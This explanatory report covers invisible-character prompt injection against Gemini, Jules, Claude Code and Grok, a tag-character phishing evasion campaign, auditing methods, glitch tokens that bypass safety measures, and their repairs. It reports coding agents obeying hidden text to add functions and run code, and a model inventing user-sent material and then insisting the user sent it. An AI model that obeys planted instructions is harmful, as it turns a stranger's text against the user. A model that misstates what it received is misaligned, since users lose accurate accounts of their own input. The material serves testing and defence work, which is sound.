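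Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarized them and said it had not acted on them. Telling the user is safer than silently ignoring the text, because the user learns that someone has tampered with the document.

The researchers then tested whether a visible request could override the hidden one. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the pasted text stopped nearly all compliance with the hidden request on all three models in the API tests. A request about format was much less reliable. When the user asked for an answer with no reminders and no closing line, Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the hidden text in six of six trials and Grok 4.5 in five of six, while the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the user's request every time. The reasoning displayed on Grok's website mentioned the conflict between the two instructions but favored the invisible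 one.

Aiersilan and colleagues report that the older models Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 followed the hidden text in every trial, which appears to contradict Graves, who found a rate near zero for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 without hints or tools. But the tasks were very different. The teachers' instruction adds something to the requested answer, so a model can follow both the user's request and the hidden text. Graves's instruction replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, and a reply that contained both answers did not count as compliance. Aiersilan and colleagues also used the chat product rather than the API, ran only twelve trials per model, and based their ratings partly on outside reports. Graves's low rate therefore doesn't show that these models ignore hidden text in general.

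Their explanation for the models that never responded is also uncertain. They argue that tag characters are lost during tokenization in Llama 3 and Mistral Large, but they show no tokenizer output. Llama 3's byte-level tokenizer can encode any character, and so can Mistral-7B's, although Mistral Large may use a different one. It is at least as likely that these models received the characters but failed to interpret them, or that the hosting service removed them.

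Training can strongly affect whether a model follows hidden text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B never followed it, while the later Qwen3-235B did in every trial. Aiersilan and colleagues conclude that the older model received the characters but could not act on them.

A result for tag characters also doesn't apply to other invisible text. In January 2026 the security company FireTail (2026) tested six chatbots with text hidden in emoji. The attack worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant.

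### Gemini and Google's response

Graves did not test Google's Gemini, the model family with the longest public record of following tag characters. In 2025, a researcher known as vict0ni, working with FireTail, tested Gemini with access to a user's calendar. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes an invitation that appears as "Meeting" in the calendar but carries extra text in tag characters, so Gemini reads out "Meeting. It is optional." The same method replaced the organizer's name and the meeting link in Gemini's account of the event, even if the victim hadn't accepted the invitation.

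FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability in multiple AI*. Google declined to treat it as a security bug. It replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving the user) and that a change would not make users less prone to such attacks, as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*.

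That describes the calendar case fairly well, since a false organizer only does harm if the user believes it, but it doesn't fit agents that act on their own. In August 2025 Rehberger hid instructions in a GitHub issue, a public report of a problem in a software project, and assigned it to Google's coding agent Jules. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how the agent approved its own plan, added the hidden function to the program and ran the code. A developer could have spotted the function by expanding the steps of the plan, but the attack didn't require anyone to believe a false statement.

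By Rehberger's account, Google had earlier accepted the problem as a valid bug, when he first reported in February 2024 that hidden instructions could influence Gemini models. The models of that time followed such text less often, but he found that this changed in 2025 with the more capable Gemini 2.5. In November 2025 he described Gemini 3 as exceptionally good at reading invisible instructions. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, hidden text in a source file made Google's programming environment download and run a program.

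On 5 August 2026, both Gemini models in Aiersilan and colleagues' API tests still followed instructions written in tag characters in every unguarded trial. Repeating some of the tests by hand on Gemini's website gave the same results. Google doesn't appear to have withdrawn its 2025 position on tag characters, though it does regard prompt injection in general as a continuing threat. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for the company's AI security team that prompt injection is not a problem one can solve and move on from.

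Anthropic's products have changed faster, though not all at once. In February 2026 Rehberger added invisible instructions to a skill, a file that teaches an AI agent how to do a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed them and ran a command. When he repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden text and refused, but the claude.ai website still had no such protection for skills, as he reports in Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*. He also scanned two public collections of skills and found invisible characters, mostly in emoji, but no sequence that looked like an instruction.

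### Tag characters in phishing emails

The largest documented use of tag characters was a phishing campaign aimed at email filters, not at language models that follow instructions. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) report in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* that Microsoft found the campaign while searching email for hidden prompts. The senders put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw a normal offer of a business loan, but the character split the word into two fragments for a filter searching for it. The messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for an AI.

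Microsoft's detection rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volumes in the first phase ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million. They fell by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after 15 May. Microsoft gives two dates for the peak, 11 and 26 February, as The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out.

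These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says other protections, such as checks on the reputation of senders and links, flagged over 99% of the messages without having to detect the tag characters. Some of its filters also read text from an image of the message, where invisible characters have no effect.

The campaign exploited a blind spot in filters, while the Gemini attacks used a hidden channel into a model. The same characters can serve both purposes, so an auditor should test the filter as well as the model. The filter test needs a separate set of messages, each containing a word the filter should catch. The auditor sends each message twice, once with the word written normally and once with an invisible character inside it. The filter may miss the altered word even if the model behind it ignores hidden instructions.

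Microsoft's first detection rule raised false alarms because it flagged every tag character, including those in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. After Microsoft excluded those emoji, most of the remaining matches outside the campaign came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

### Running the test

An auditor can adapt Graves's design to a particular product. The test should place the hidden text where a stranger's text would arrive, such as an email, a web page or a tool result, and give the model the same tools it has in normal use. It should cover tag characters, zero-width characters and variation selectors separately. The open-source testing program garak has probes for tag characters and variation selectors, described in garak's *Ascii Smuggling*.

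Each question needs at least three controls. The first has no hidden text and measures how often the model gives the right answer anyway. The second puts the instruction in visible text to test whether the model would follow it at all. If the model refuses the visible instruction, its refusal of the hidden one is little evidence of how it handles invisible characters. The third replaces the hidden instruction with a meaningless string of invisible characters, as long as the hidden instruction, to test whether the characters merely disrupt the answer.

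If the model doesn't react to the hidden text, it may have ignored the characters or never received them. The auditor should check by comparing the input token counts, which many APIs report, with and without the hidden text. If the count rises when the text is added, the characters probably reached the tokenizer. If it stays the same, the provider may have removed them. This check isn't conclusive, because a provider could count tokens before filtering.

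Testers should report results for each hint level separately, because an average over all levels depends mainly on how many hinted cases they chose to include. They should report the unhinted rate with the product's usual tools as its exposure. The hinted rates show how much worse that exposure could get if an attacker gained control of part of the prompt.

Small samples leave wide margins of error. Each of the three models in the August API tests had six successes in six trials. Under the Wilson 95% interval, the method Graves used, that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%, and one success in 90 trials (1.1%) is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance falls to 5% at about 300 trials, so an auditor needs about 300 trials with no successes to rule out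 a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

Repeating a question doesn't give an independent trial, because a model that resists a hidden instruction once will probably resist it again. Adding new questions therefore improves the estimate more than repeating old ones. Graves's 90 outputs per condition came from only 30 questions, so the true margins are wider than the formula gives.

Grading errors can distort the results in both directions. Graves's program searched each reply for the expected words. On control questions with no hidden text, it marked between 62% and 90% of replies correct. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these questions fell from 82% without tools to 62% with them. Graves attributes the drop mainly to longer replies that the program failed to match. The program could also have missed replies in which a model followed the hidden text.

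A search for a code word can also overcount obedience, because a model that warns the user, as Claude Opus 5 did, may quote the hidden instruction, including the code word. The grading needs a separate category for replies that report the hidden text, and a person should read a sample from every category. In tests of agents, the auditor should also check the record of tool calls, since an agent can carry out a hidden command without mentioning it in its reply.

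## Finding and repairing under-trained tokens

A tokenizer can encode a string without loss and still produce a token that the model has hardly learned. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat to repeat "Mediabestanden", the Dutch word for media files, and it answered "hello world". The word is a single entry in Llama 2's vocabulary, but it was too rare in the training text for the model to learn. Product names, database fields and identifiers in code can contain such tokens by accident, so these failures can happen without an attacker.

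An under-trained token is one that received too little training, whereas a glitch token is one that makes a model behave abnormally when it reads it. The two groups overlap only partly, which is one reason published counts for similar models range from a few hundred tokens to more than 20,000.

### How a string gets a token but no training

In the model from *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026), a string becomes a token in a BPE vocabulary if its frequency in the tokenizer's text sample reaches a cutoff that depends on vocabulary size. Each dataset in the sample adds to that frequency. Common strings would pass the cutoff even if any one dataset were removed, but a rare string may pass only because one dataset repeats it.

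Suppose the cutoff is 1,000 occurrences and a username appears 2,000 times on one forum and 40 times elsewhere on the web. The username becomes a token. If the developer leaves the forum out of the model's training text, the token appears there at most 40 times. The cutoff is a simplification, since each merge changes which pairs remain, but one website can shape a vocabulary in this way.

The BigCode project published the text it used to train the tokenizer for StarCoder2, a family of code models, so Land and Bartolo (*Fishing for Magikarp*, 2024) could trace several tokens to their source. One source was a document that used a long run of Latin filler text to show the maximum length of a Java variable name. Another was a single file of Wordle solutions, sorted by dialect, which produced the token "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a Swiss German dialect.

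The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username with a leading space that has its own entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to it in 2023. Land and Bartolo found that the token is severely under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two models from other developers that reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, but it was not among the tokens they confirmed as under-trained in GPT-2 itself. Since all three models share a vocabulary, the difference must come from their training.

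BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it keeps the shorter tokens after merging them into a longer one. GPT-2's tokenizer has entries for both " TheNitromeFan" and " TheNitrome", but the shorter token appears only when the text does not continue with "Fan". If nearly every occurrence of " TheNitrome" in the training text is part of the full username, the shorter token gets almost no training.

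Differences in data cleaning have the same effect. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the newline appears to be untrained, including the tab. Land and Bartolo suspect that the training text was cleaned in a way that users' text is not.

### Checking the vocabulary and the weights

Land and Bartolo's method has three steps and requires access to the model's weights.

The first step is to check that the tokenizer can produce every token in its vocabulary. A program decodes each token ID to text, encodes that text again and compares the result with the original ID. If they differ, ordinary text can never produce the token. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) found 224 unreachable tokens among the 32,000 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Cohere's Command R has more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that are unreachable. Unreachable tokens do no direct harm, but they waste space and often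 reveal a configuration error. Google corrected its Gemma tokenizer after Land and Bartolo reported that it always split certain HTML tags that had their own tokens.

The second step ranks the remaining tokens by their vectors. A model uses an input vector e(t) to read token t and an output vector o(t) to predict it. Some models have "tied" embeddings, meaning that they use the same table of vectors for both.

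With untied embeddings, the indicator is the length of the input vector:

n(t) = ‖e(t)‖

Training changes a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the text, apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. The vector of a token that never occurs therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value. The lower n(t) is, the more likely the token is under-trained.

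With tied embeddings this does not work, because training adjusts every output vector at every step. Tokens that are never the right answer all move in a similar direction, away from the model's average output. Land and Bartolo find this direction from a set R of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders or bytes that never occur in UTF-8, and average their output vectors:

u = (1/|R|) · Σ o(r), summed over all r in R

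The indicator is the cosine distance between a token's vector and this average:

d(t) = 1 − o(t)·u / (‖o(t)‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

The third step tests the top 2% of candidates on the model. It uses three prompts that make the model very likely to output the tested token if that token is normal, for example by showing many identical pairs of input and output. The program confirms a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all three prompts.

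Land and Bartolo validated the indicators on OLMo v1.7, an open model for which they had counts of how often each token occurred in training. Both indicators tracked these counts closely. When they tested the whole vocabulary instead of the top 2%, the number of confirmed tokens rose only from 175 to 191. (Ranking by output vectors instead confirmed 177 to 179.)

The auditor has to know how the developer applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo used none on its embeddings, so the length of an input vector is of little use and only the output indicator works. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affected only the weights in use at each step, so unused vectors did not shrink to zero, though they were still shorter than most.

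A third check on the weights looks for groups of related tokens in the output table. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) used it to find a known glitch token, a Chinese phrase about plants, in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B without running the model. However, one token that users had already reported is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how many others the check would miss.

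### How many tokens they confirmed

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 / 999 | 0.20% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 / 993 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | its own | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
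| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | its own | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | its own | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of tokens are under-trained. The main cause is a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, as the rows that share a tokenizer show. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the same collection of text as their tokenizer and have almost no under-trained tokens. OLMo has nearly the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has more than ten times as many.

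The figures for Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2B are probably too low. The test covered only the top 2% of tokens, so the measured share could not exceed 2%. In Qwen1.5, the test confirmed 83% of these candidates, so there were probably more beyond the cutoff.

Some of these tokens involve the invisible characters from earlier sections. In Command R, Land and Bartolo found tokens that combine part of the English flag emoji with tag characters. They traced these tokens to a program that replaces pictures of flags with emoji when it converts Wikipedia pages to text, and warned that other models may have the same problem. Mistral 7B's token for U+EFC0, a private-use character with no standard meaning, is consistently among the model's least trained.

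Ranking by weights also misses some glitch tokens. GlitchMiner instead searches for tokens that make the model uncertain about its next word. It starts from one token, estimates the uncertainty for the 32 nearest tokens, tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the most uncertain of them. Across ten models, with 2,000 tokens tested on each, it found an average of 980 glitch tokens, compared with 886 for ranking by vector length. The gap was widest on Llama-2-7B-chat, where GlitchMiner found 532 and the ranking found 186. On Qwen2.5-7B the simpler ranking did slightly better, so it remains a sensible first pass.

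### When a model cannot spell a token

Later work often defines glitch tokens purely by behaviour. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a test in which the model has to repeat a token, spell it out and count its characters. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran these three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten open models and counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed at least one task. The share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.86% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B.

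The table compares this with stricter tests on similar models. A dash means that the researchers gave no count for that model.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on all three prompts, top 2% of candidates (Land and Bartolo) | 20 | 556 |
| Wrong top prediction on all three prompts, 2,000 candidates (Wu and colleagues) | 532 | 1,164 |
| Wrong answer to one repetition prompt, almost the whole vocabulary (Fan and colleagues) | 4,743 | – |
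| No exact repetition, whole vocabulary (*GlitchPatch*) | – | 11,733 |
| Failure to repeat, spell or count, whole vocabulary (*GlitchPatch*) | – | 22,026 |

Spelling and counting explain only part of the difference. Even the tokens that fail repetition make up 6.8% to 9.6% of the vocabulary in the ten models. Testing the whole vocabulary may not add many tokens either, since it added only 16 in OLMo.

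The criterion for failure probably matters more. A model can give the right token a probability of 30% and still answer with another one. The looser tests count that as a failure, but 30% is far above Land and Bartolo's limit of 1%. The result of a single prompt also depends on its wording, so Wu and colleagues require a token to fail on three prompts. Exact matching may add more cases, because many tokens begin with a space that models often leave out when repeating the token. The ten-model test also includes tokens that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo exclude.

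Poor spelling is weak evidence that training text was missing. A token's vector doesn't list its letters, so a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its characters. Pooled over the ten models, 55% of the tokens that failed GlitchQuiz failed repetition, 23% passed repetition but failed spelling, and 22% failed only counting.

Comparing a small and a large model with the same vocabulary helps to separate the causes:

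| Failure | Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | Gemma 4, E4B → 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Does not repeat the token | 11,733 → 10,049 (−14%) | 23,464 → 21,740 (−7%) |
| Repeats it but does not spell it | 4,846 → 3,439 (−29%) | 11,688 → 7,820 (−33%) |
| Fails only to count its characters | 5,447 → 2,390 (−56%) | 13,135 → 6,485 (−51%) |

If a token is missing from the training text, a larger model trained on similar text should have nearly as much trouble with it. The repetition failures fit this pattern. The counting failures fall by half in the larger model, which suggests that they mostly reflect general ability.

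Tang and colleagues counter that at least 80% of every vocabulary passes the counting task, so the failures must be specific to certain tokens. But some tokens are harder to count than others because they are longer or come from a less familiar script. An auditor looking for gaps in training should therefore use repetition with several prompts, and treat spelling and counting as separate measurements. Spelling and counting still matter for a product that must copy serial numbers or check passwords.

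### Tokens that hold part of a character

Incomplete tokens, which hold only part of a character, also cause trouble in byte-level tokenizers. A token that ends in E2 88, the first two bytes of ∀, must be followed by a token that starts with a third byte. Any of 64 bytes could complete a character there, but the model may see only a few of these combinations in ordinary text.

A model can fail on an incomplete token that was frequent in training if the token appears next to an unfamiliar one. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from tokens that were individually well trained. Models often failed on these pairs, but far less often when the same text was tokenized differently. The failures therefore came from the combination of tokens, since the characters and individual tokens were all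 familiar.

Testing one token at a time cannot find these failures. Land and Bartolo exclude incomplete tokens because a prompt can't contain half a character. An auditor has to test pairs in which the second token completes a character that the first one starts. Pairs that the tokenizer doesn't produce from the resulting text can be skipped, since users can't trigger them by typing. Running the same text with a different segmentation then shows whether the pair causes the failure.

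### Reports from commercial models

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a closed model, but they can often guess which tokens to test. If an open model uses the same tokenizer, its under-trained tokens are good candidates. Otherwise, they can look for long tokens that are part of even longer ones. Land and Bartolo put the candidates into a list of made-up passwords and asked the model to reformat the list without changing anything. All OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of the strings. Claude 2.1 failed on some, while the Claude 3 models failed on none, probably because Anthropic had changed the tokenizer.

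GPT-4o's tokenizer introduced new under-trained tokens, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. One rare Chinese character appeared to make the model end its answer.

More recent reports should be read with care, because users call many kinds of strange output a glitch. Tang and colleagues cite user reports about GPT-6, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 as evidence that the problem persists in current models. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), the report on Claude, describes its responses to a short message that announces attached material but doesn't include it. Claude often wrote the material itself, in the voice of an imagined user, instead of pointing out that it was missing. When asked about it afterwards, Claude insisted that the user had sent the text.

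That is probably not a glitch token. The message consists of common words and punctuation, and variants with other words also worked. Hruss suspects that the model treats the message as an unfinished prompt and continues it. Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 …* (2026) reports a similar effect from plain punctuation in a test of 649 requests, which also suggests that no single token is the cause. The behaviour was hard to reproduce. One user saw it about 70% of the time, another never saw it in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website, and some concluded that Anthropic had already fixed it there.

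An auditor can distinguish the two by rewording the message to remove the suspected token. A failure caused by a glitch token then disappears, but this one persisted as long as the message still looked unfinished.

The first paper by Tang and colleagues provides better evidence on commercial systems. They found that glitch tokens can bypass safety mechanisms and that tokens found in one model also cause unsafe behaviour in others, including commercial models and moderation systems. They reported their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

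### Deleting the merge that builds the token

The obvious repair is to delete the merge rule that creates a faulty token, so the tokenizer stops one step earlier and uses two familiar pieces instead. Tang and colleagues tried this in two models on every token that had failed GlitchQuiz.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
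| Glitch tokens in the vocabulary, before → after | 17.17% → 18.91% | 11.86% → 12.74% |

The repair made both models worse. It fixed a large share of the glitch tokens but also broke a small share of the much larger set of normal tokens. In Llama, it fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

The damage occurs because the tokenizer builds longer words from the same merges. "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen's vocabulary, but the tokenizer also forms it as a step in building "Infrastructure". Without that merge, the common word "Infrastructure" becomes three tokens, and the model fails the test on it.

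No single depth of merge deletion works for all tokens. Also deleting the merges that produce the two pieces lowered the share of fixed tokens to 33.14% in Llama but raised it to 44.23% in Qwen. Deleting one more level raised the share in Llama and lowered it in Qwen. Each additional level also broke more normal tokens.

### Replacing one token ID

GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens after the tokenizer has encoded the text, without changing the merge rules. It looks up each token ID in a table of known glitch tokens and, if the table has a replacement, substitutes a sequence of other tokens that decodes to the same bytes. For example, it gives "rastructure" a new segmentation when it appears on its own, but leaves "Infrastructure" whole because its ID isn't in the table. The method relies on models' tolerance for segmentations other than the usual one.

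The work lies in building the table. For each glitch token, the program lists the ways to write its bytes with tokens that passed GlitchQuiz. It ranks them by how often the individual pieces and neighbouring pairs fail a few short tests, and keeps the best eight. It then tests each candidate p for the glitch token g on the model and calculates

U(g, p) = F/m − κ · R/m₊ − λ · Δ/B

The symbols have these meanings:

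- m is the number of test prompts, twelve by default, and m₊ is the number that the model passes with the original token.
- F is the number of failed prompts that the model now passes, and R the number of passed prompts that it now fails.
- Δ is the number of added tokens, and B is the most that a replacement may add, which is eight.
- κ = 2 makes breaking a prompt cost more than fixing one gains, and λ = 0.02 slightly favours short replacements.

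The program chooses the candidate with the highest U if that value exceeds 0.05. Suppose the model passes six of the twelve prompts with the original token. A candidate that fixes five, breaks one and adds two tokens scores 5/12 − 2 · 1/6 − 0.02 · 2/8, or about 0.08, which is just above the threshold. If it broke two prompts, the score would be negative.

Each candidate must also pass three basic checks, and the winner must pass four more prompts that were not used to select it. If it fails any of these, the original token stays.

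Choosing a path for each token fixes many more glitch tokens than applying one rule to all of them. On three models, always splitting a token into the two pieces from its last merge fixed 38% to 44% of glitch tokens. Spelling tokens out in single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%, even with no limit on length. GlitchPatch, which chooses a path for each token, fixed 85% to 89% on the same models.

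### Comparison with other repairs

The three rival methods change the model rather than its input. GlitchProber, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), corrects unusual neuron values while the model runs. GlitchEdit, from the first paper by Tang and colleagues, mixes a glitch token's vector with those of its normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, adds a small trained component that switches on when the input contains a glitch token.

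| Method | Mean fix rate | Normal tokens broken, of about 1.58 million | Added response time | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | – | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | about 9.2% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | none | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | about 1% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | below 0.1% | 6.1% |

The fix rates are means over the ten models. GlitchPatch's fix rate ranged from 80.50% to 91.04% and was the highest on every model. It reduced the mean share of glitch tokens from 14.88% to 2.27%.

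These figures come from GlitchPatch's developers, and the rival methods scored higher in their own developers' tests. Fan and colleagues report a mean repair rate of 86.88% for GlitchCleaner, and *GlitchProber* gives 50.06% for its own method. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GlitchCleaner repaired 95.09% of tokens in its developers' test and 68.07% in the comparison above. Fan and colleagues trained and tested it with the same prompt, mainly on repetition, while the comparison also requires spelling and counting. The comparison's ranking is plausible, but the 14-point gap depends partly on the choice of test.

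That choice also favours GlitchPatch because splitting a token into smaller pieces can make its characters easier to count even if the token was well trained, so some of the "repaired" tokens may never have been faulty. Counting only repetition failures lowers the mean fix rate slightly, to 82.24%.

Other tests confirm that the replacement helps in ordinary use. With the original token, a model described "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts. With the repaired token, it answered correctly. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens on each of five models, using questions about named things, exact copying and code completion, and the replacement raised mean accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. On ten models, it also reduced loss, the usual measure of how hard text is to predict, by 3.8% on text that followed a glitch token. That result doesn't depend directly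 on spelling, so it is better evidence that many of the original tokens carried poor information.

The zero in the table follows from the design. If a text contains no token from the table, the model receives the same IDs as before and behaves the same way. This guarantee does not cover text that triggers a replacement. In a test of 1,500 questions about words next to a repaired token, six answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong.

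The average score on four benchmarks of general ability, covering knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, changed by at most 0.025 percentage points on any model, with a mean gain of 0.008. Only 1.5% of the benchmark questions triggered a replacement, so the scores could barely have moved. Of the 489 questions that did, five answers improved and two got worse.

For the last column, the researchers inserted randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and another language model judged the replies. GlitchPatch reduced the share of unsafe replies from 23.4% to 6.1%. The researchers give no rate for the same requests without glitch tokens, so it is unclear how many of the remaining unsafe replies are related to tokenization. GlitchEdit beat GlitchCleaner on this measure despite its lower fix rate, so success on a spelling test is a poor guide to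 safety.

In the first paper by Tang and colleagues, GlitchEdit had a much larger effect, lowering the unsafe share from 96.36% to 2.87%. Tang and colleagues measured deliberate exploitation there, while random tokens are closer to what a model receives by accident. The higher starting figure is therefore the better estimate of what a determined attacker can achieve.

### Limits of the repair

GlitchPatch can only replace tokens that someone has found. It works on one token at a time, so a table built from single-token tests won't cover incomplete tokens that fail only in certain pairs. It also changes only how the input is segmented, which may not help if the model can't produce a token correctly.

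In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens are single bytes or other short units that can't be written any other way with the vocabulary. Another 7.5% had alternatives but were not repaired, mostly because no alternative scored high enough.

The table is specific to one version of one model, so any change to the weights, including fine-tuning, requires a new one. Building a table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The program also has to change token IDs before they reach the model. A company that runs its own model can do this, but a customer who sends text to a provider's API usually can't. The customer can still test the names and identifiers that matter to the product and rewrite those that fail, for example by adding a space or hyphen where the meaning allows it.

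GlitchPatch also gives the model token sequences that the model's tokenizer would never produce. A provider that rejects non-canonical sequences as a sign of tampering has to run that check before GlitchPatch makes its replacements, or it will reject the repaired inputs.

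## Checking whether one text can reach the model as different token sequences

GlitchPatch can replace a faulty token because a vocabulary usually allows several token sequences for the same text. The tokenizer always chooses one of them, the canonical tokenization, and models train almost entirely on canonical sequences. But software that handles token IDs directly can pass a model any of the others. An auditor has to find out who can send these sequences in a given product and how the model responds to them.

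### Counting the segmentations

Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into p and enguin, but its vocabulary also contains peng and uin, which spell the same word (Geh, Shao and Van Den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). Each of the six gaps between the word's seven letters can be cut or left uncut, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 segmentations.

The vocabulary lowers this number, because every piece must be an entry. Let N(i) be the number of ways to write the first i letters, with N(0) = 1. Then

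N(i) = Σ N(j), summed over all j < i for which letters j + 1 to i form a token

Suppose the vocabulary held only the single letters and the tokens peng, uin and enguin. The first four letters of penguin would then have two tokenizations, so N(4) = 2. The last token of the whole word could be n, uin or enguin, so N(7) = N(6) + N(4) + N(1) = 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Llama 3's actual vocabulary contains other tokens that fit the word, so the true number lies between 5 and 64.

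A whole sentence can have an enormous number of valid segmentations, depending on the language and the tokenizer. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that an average Tamil sentence has about 10⁷² with Gemma 3's tokenizer and 10¹⁰ with Qwen3's. An average Gujarati sentence has about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma 3's and 13 with Qwen3's. Qwen3's tokenizer allows fewer alternatives because it already splits these languages almost into single characters.

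To test whether a sequence is canonical, a program decodes it to text, encodes the text again and compares the IDs. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give examples from GPT-2's tokenizer:

| Original tokens | Tokens after decoding and encoding again | Canonical? |
|---|---|---|
| th · x | th · x | yes |
| t · he | the | no |
| tha · n · ks | thanks | no |
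| Th · inging | T · hing · ing | no |

The last row shows that the canonical sequence isn't always the shortest one.

Models can also produce non-canonical sequences, because they give every token some probability at each step, but they usually don't. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that the canonical sequence has nearly all of a text's total probability.

### How well models read other segmentations

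In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 20 English benchmarks. They encoded each prompt with the canonical segmentation, with a finer random one, and as single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi later ran six benchmarks across 27 languages. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each model kept.

| Test | Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
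| English (Zheng and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| 27 languages (Ghosh and Jyothi) | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

These shares overstate how much accuracy the models keep on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. On a set of hard science questions, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random segmentation, so it kept 51%. But guessing among four options gives about 25%, and above that level its accuracy fell from 52 points to 14.6, so it kept only 28%.

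A different segmentation can also help. Llama 3.1, like GPT-4, groups digits in threes from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Much of the tolerance comes from instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to answer requests. Base models, which lack this training, responded to prompts split into single-character tokens with garbled text such as "haviin". Yet when asked to repeat words written in unusual tokens, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was correct 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the tuned version (92.0%). Neither version could reliably distinguish such a word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions recognize the word but process it as if it contained typos, and that the base model imitates these typos while the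 tuned model ignores them. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model to report that its input was non-canonical, and needs a program that compares the token IDs.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. In most layers, the internal states for different segmentations of a prompt became more alike but never identical. The model failed some programming problems with the canonical token sequence but solved them with another.

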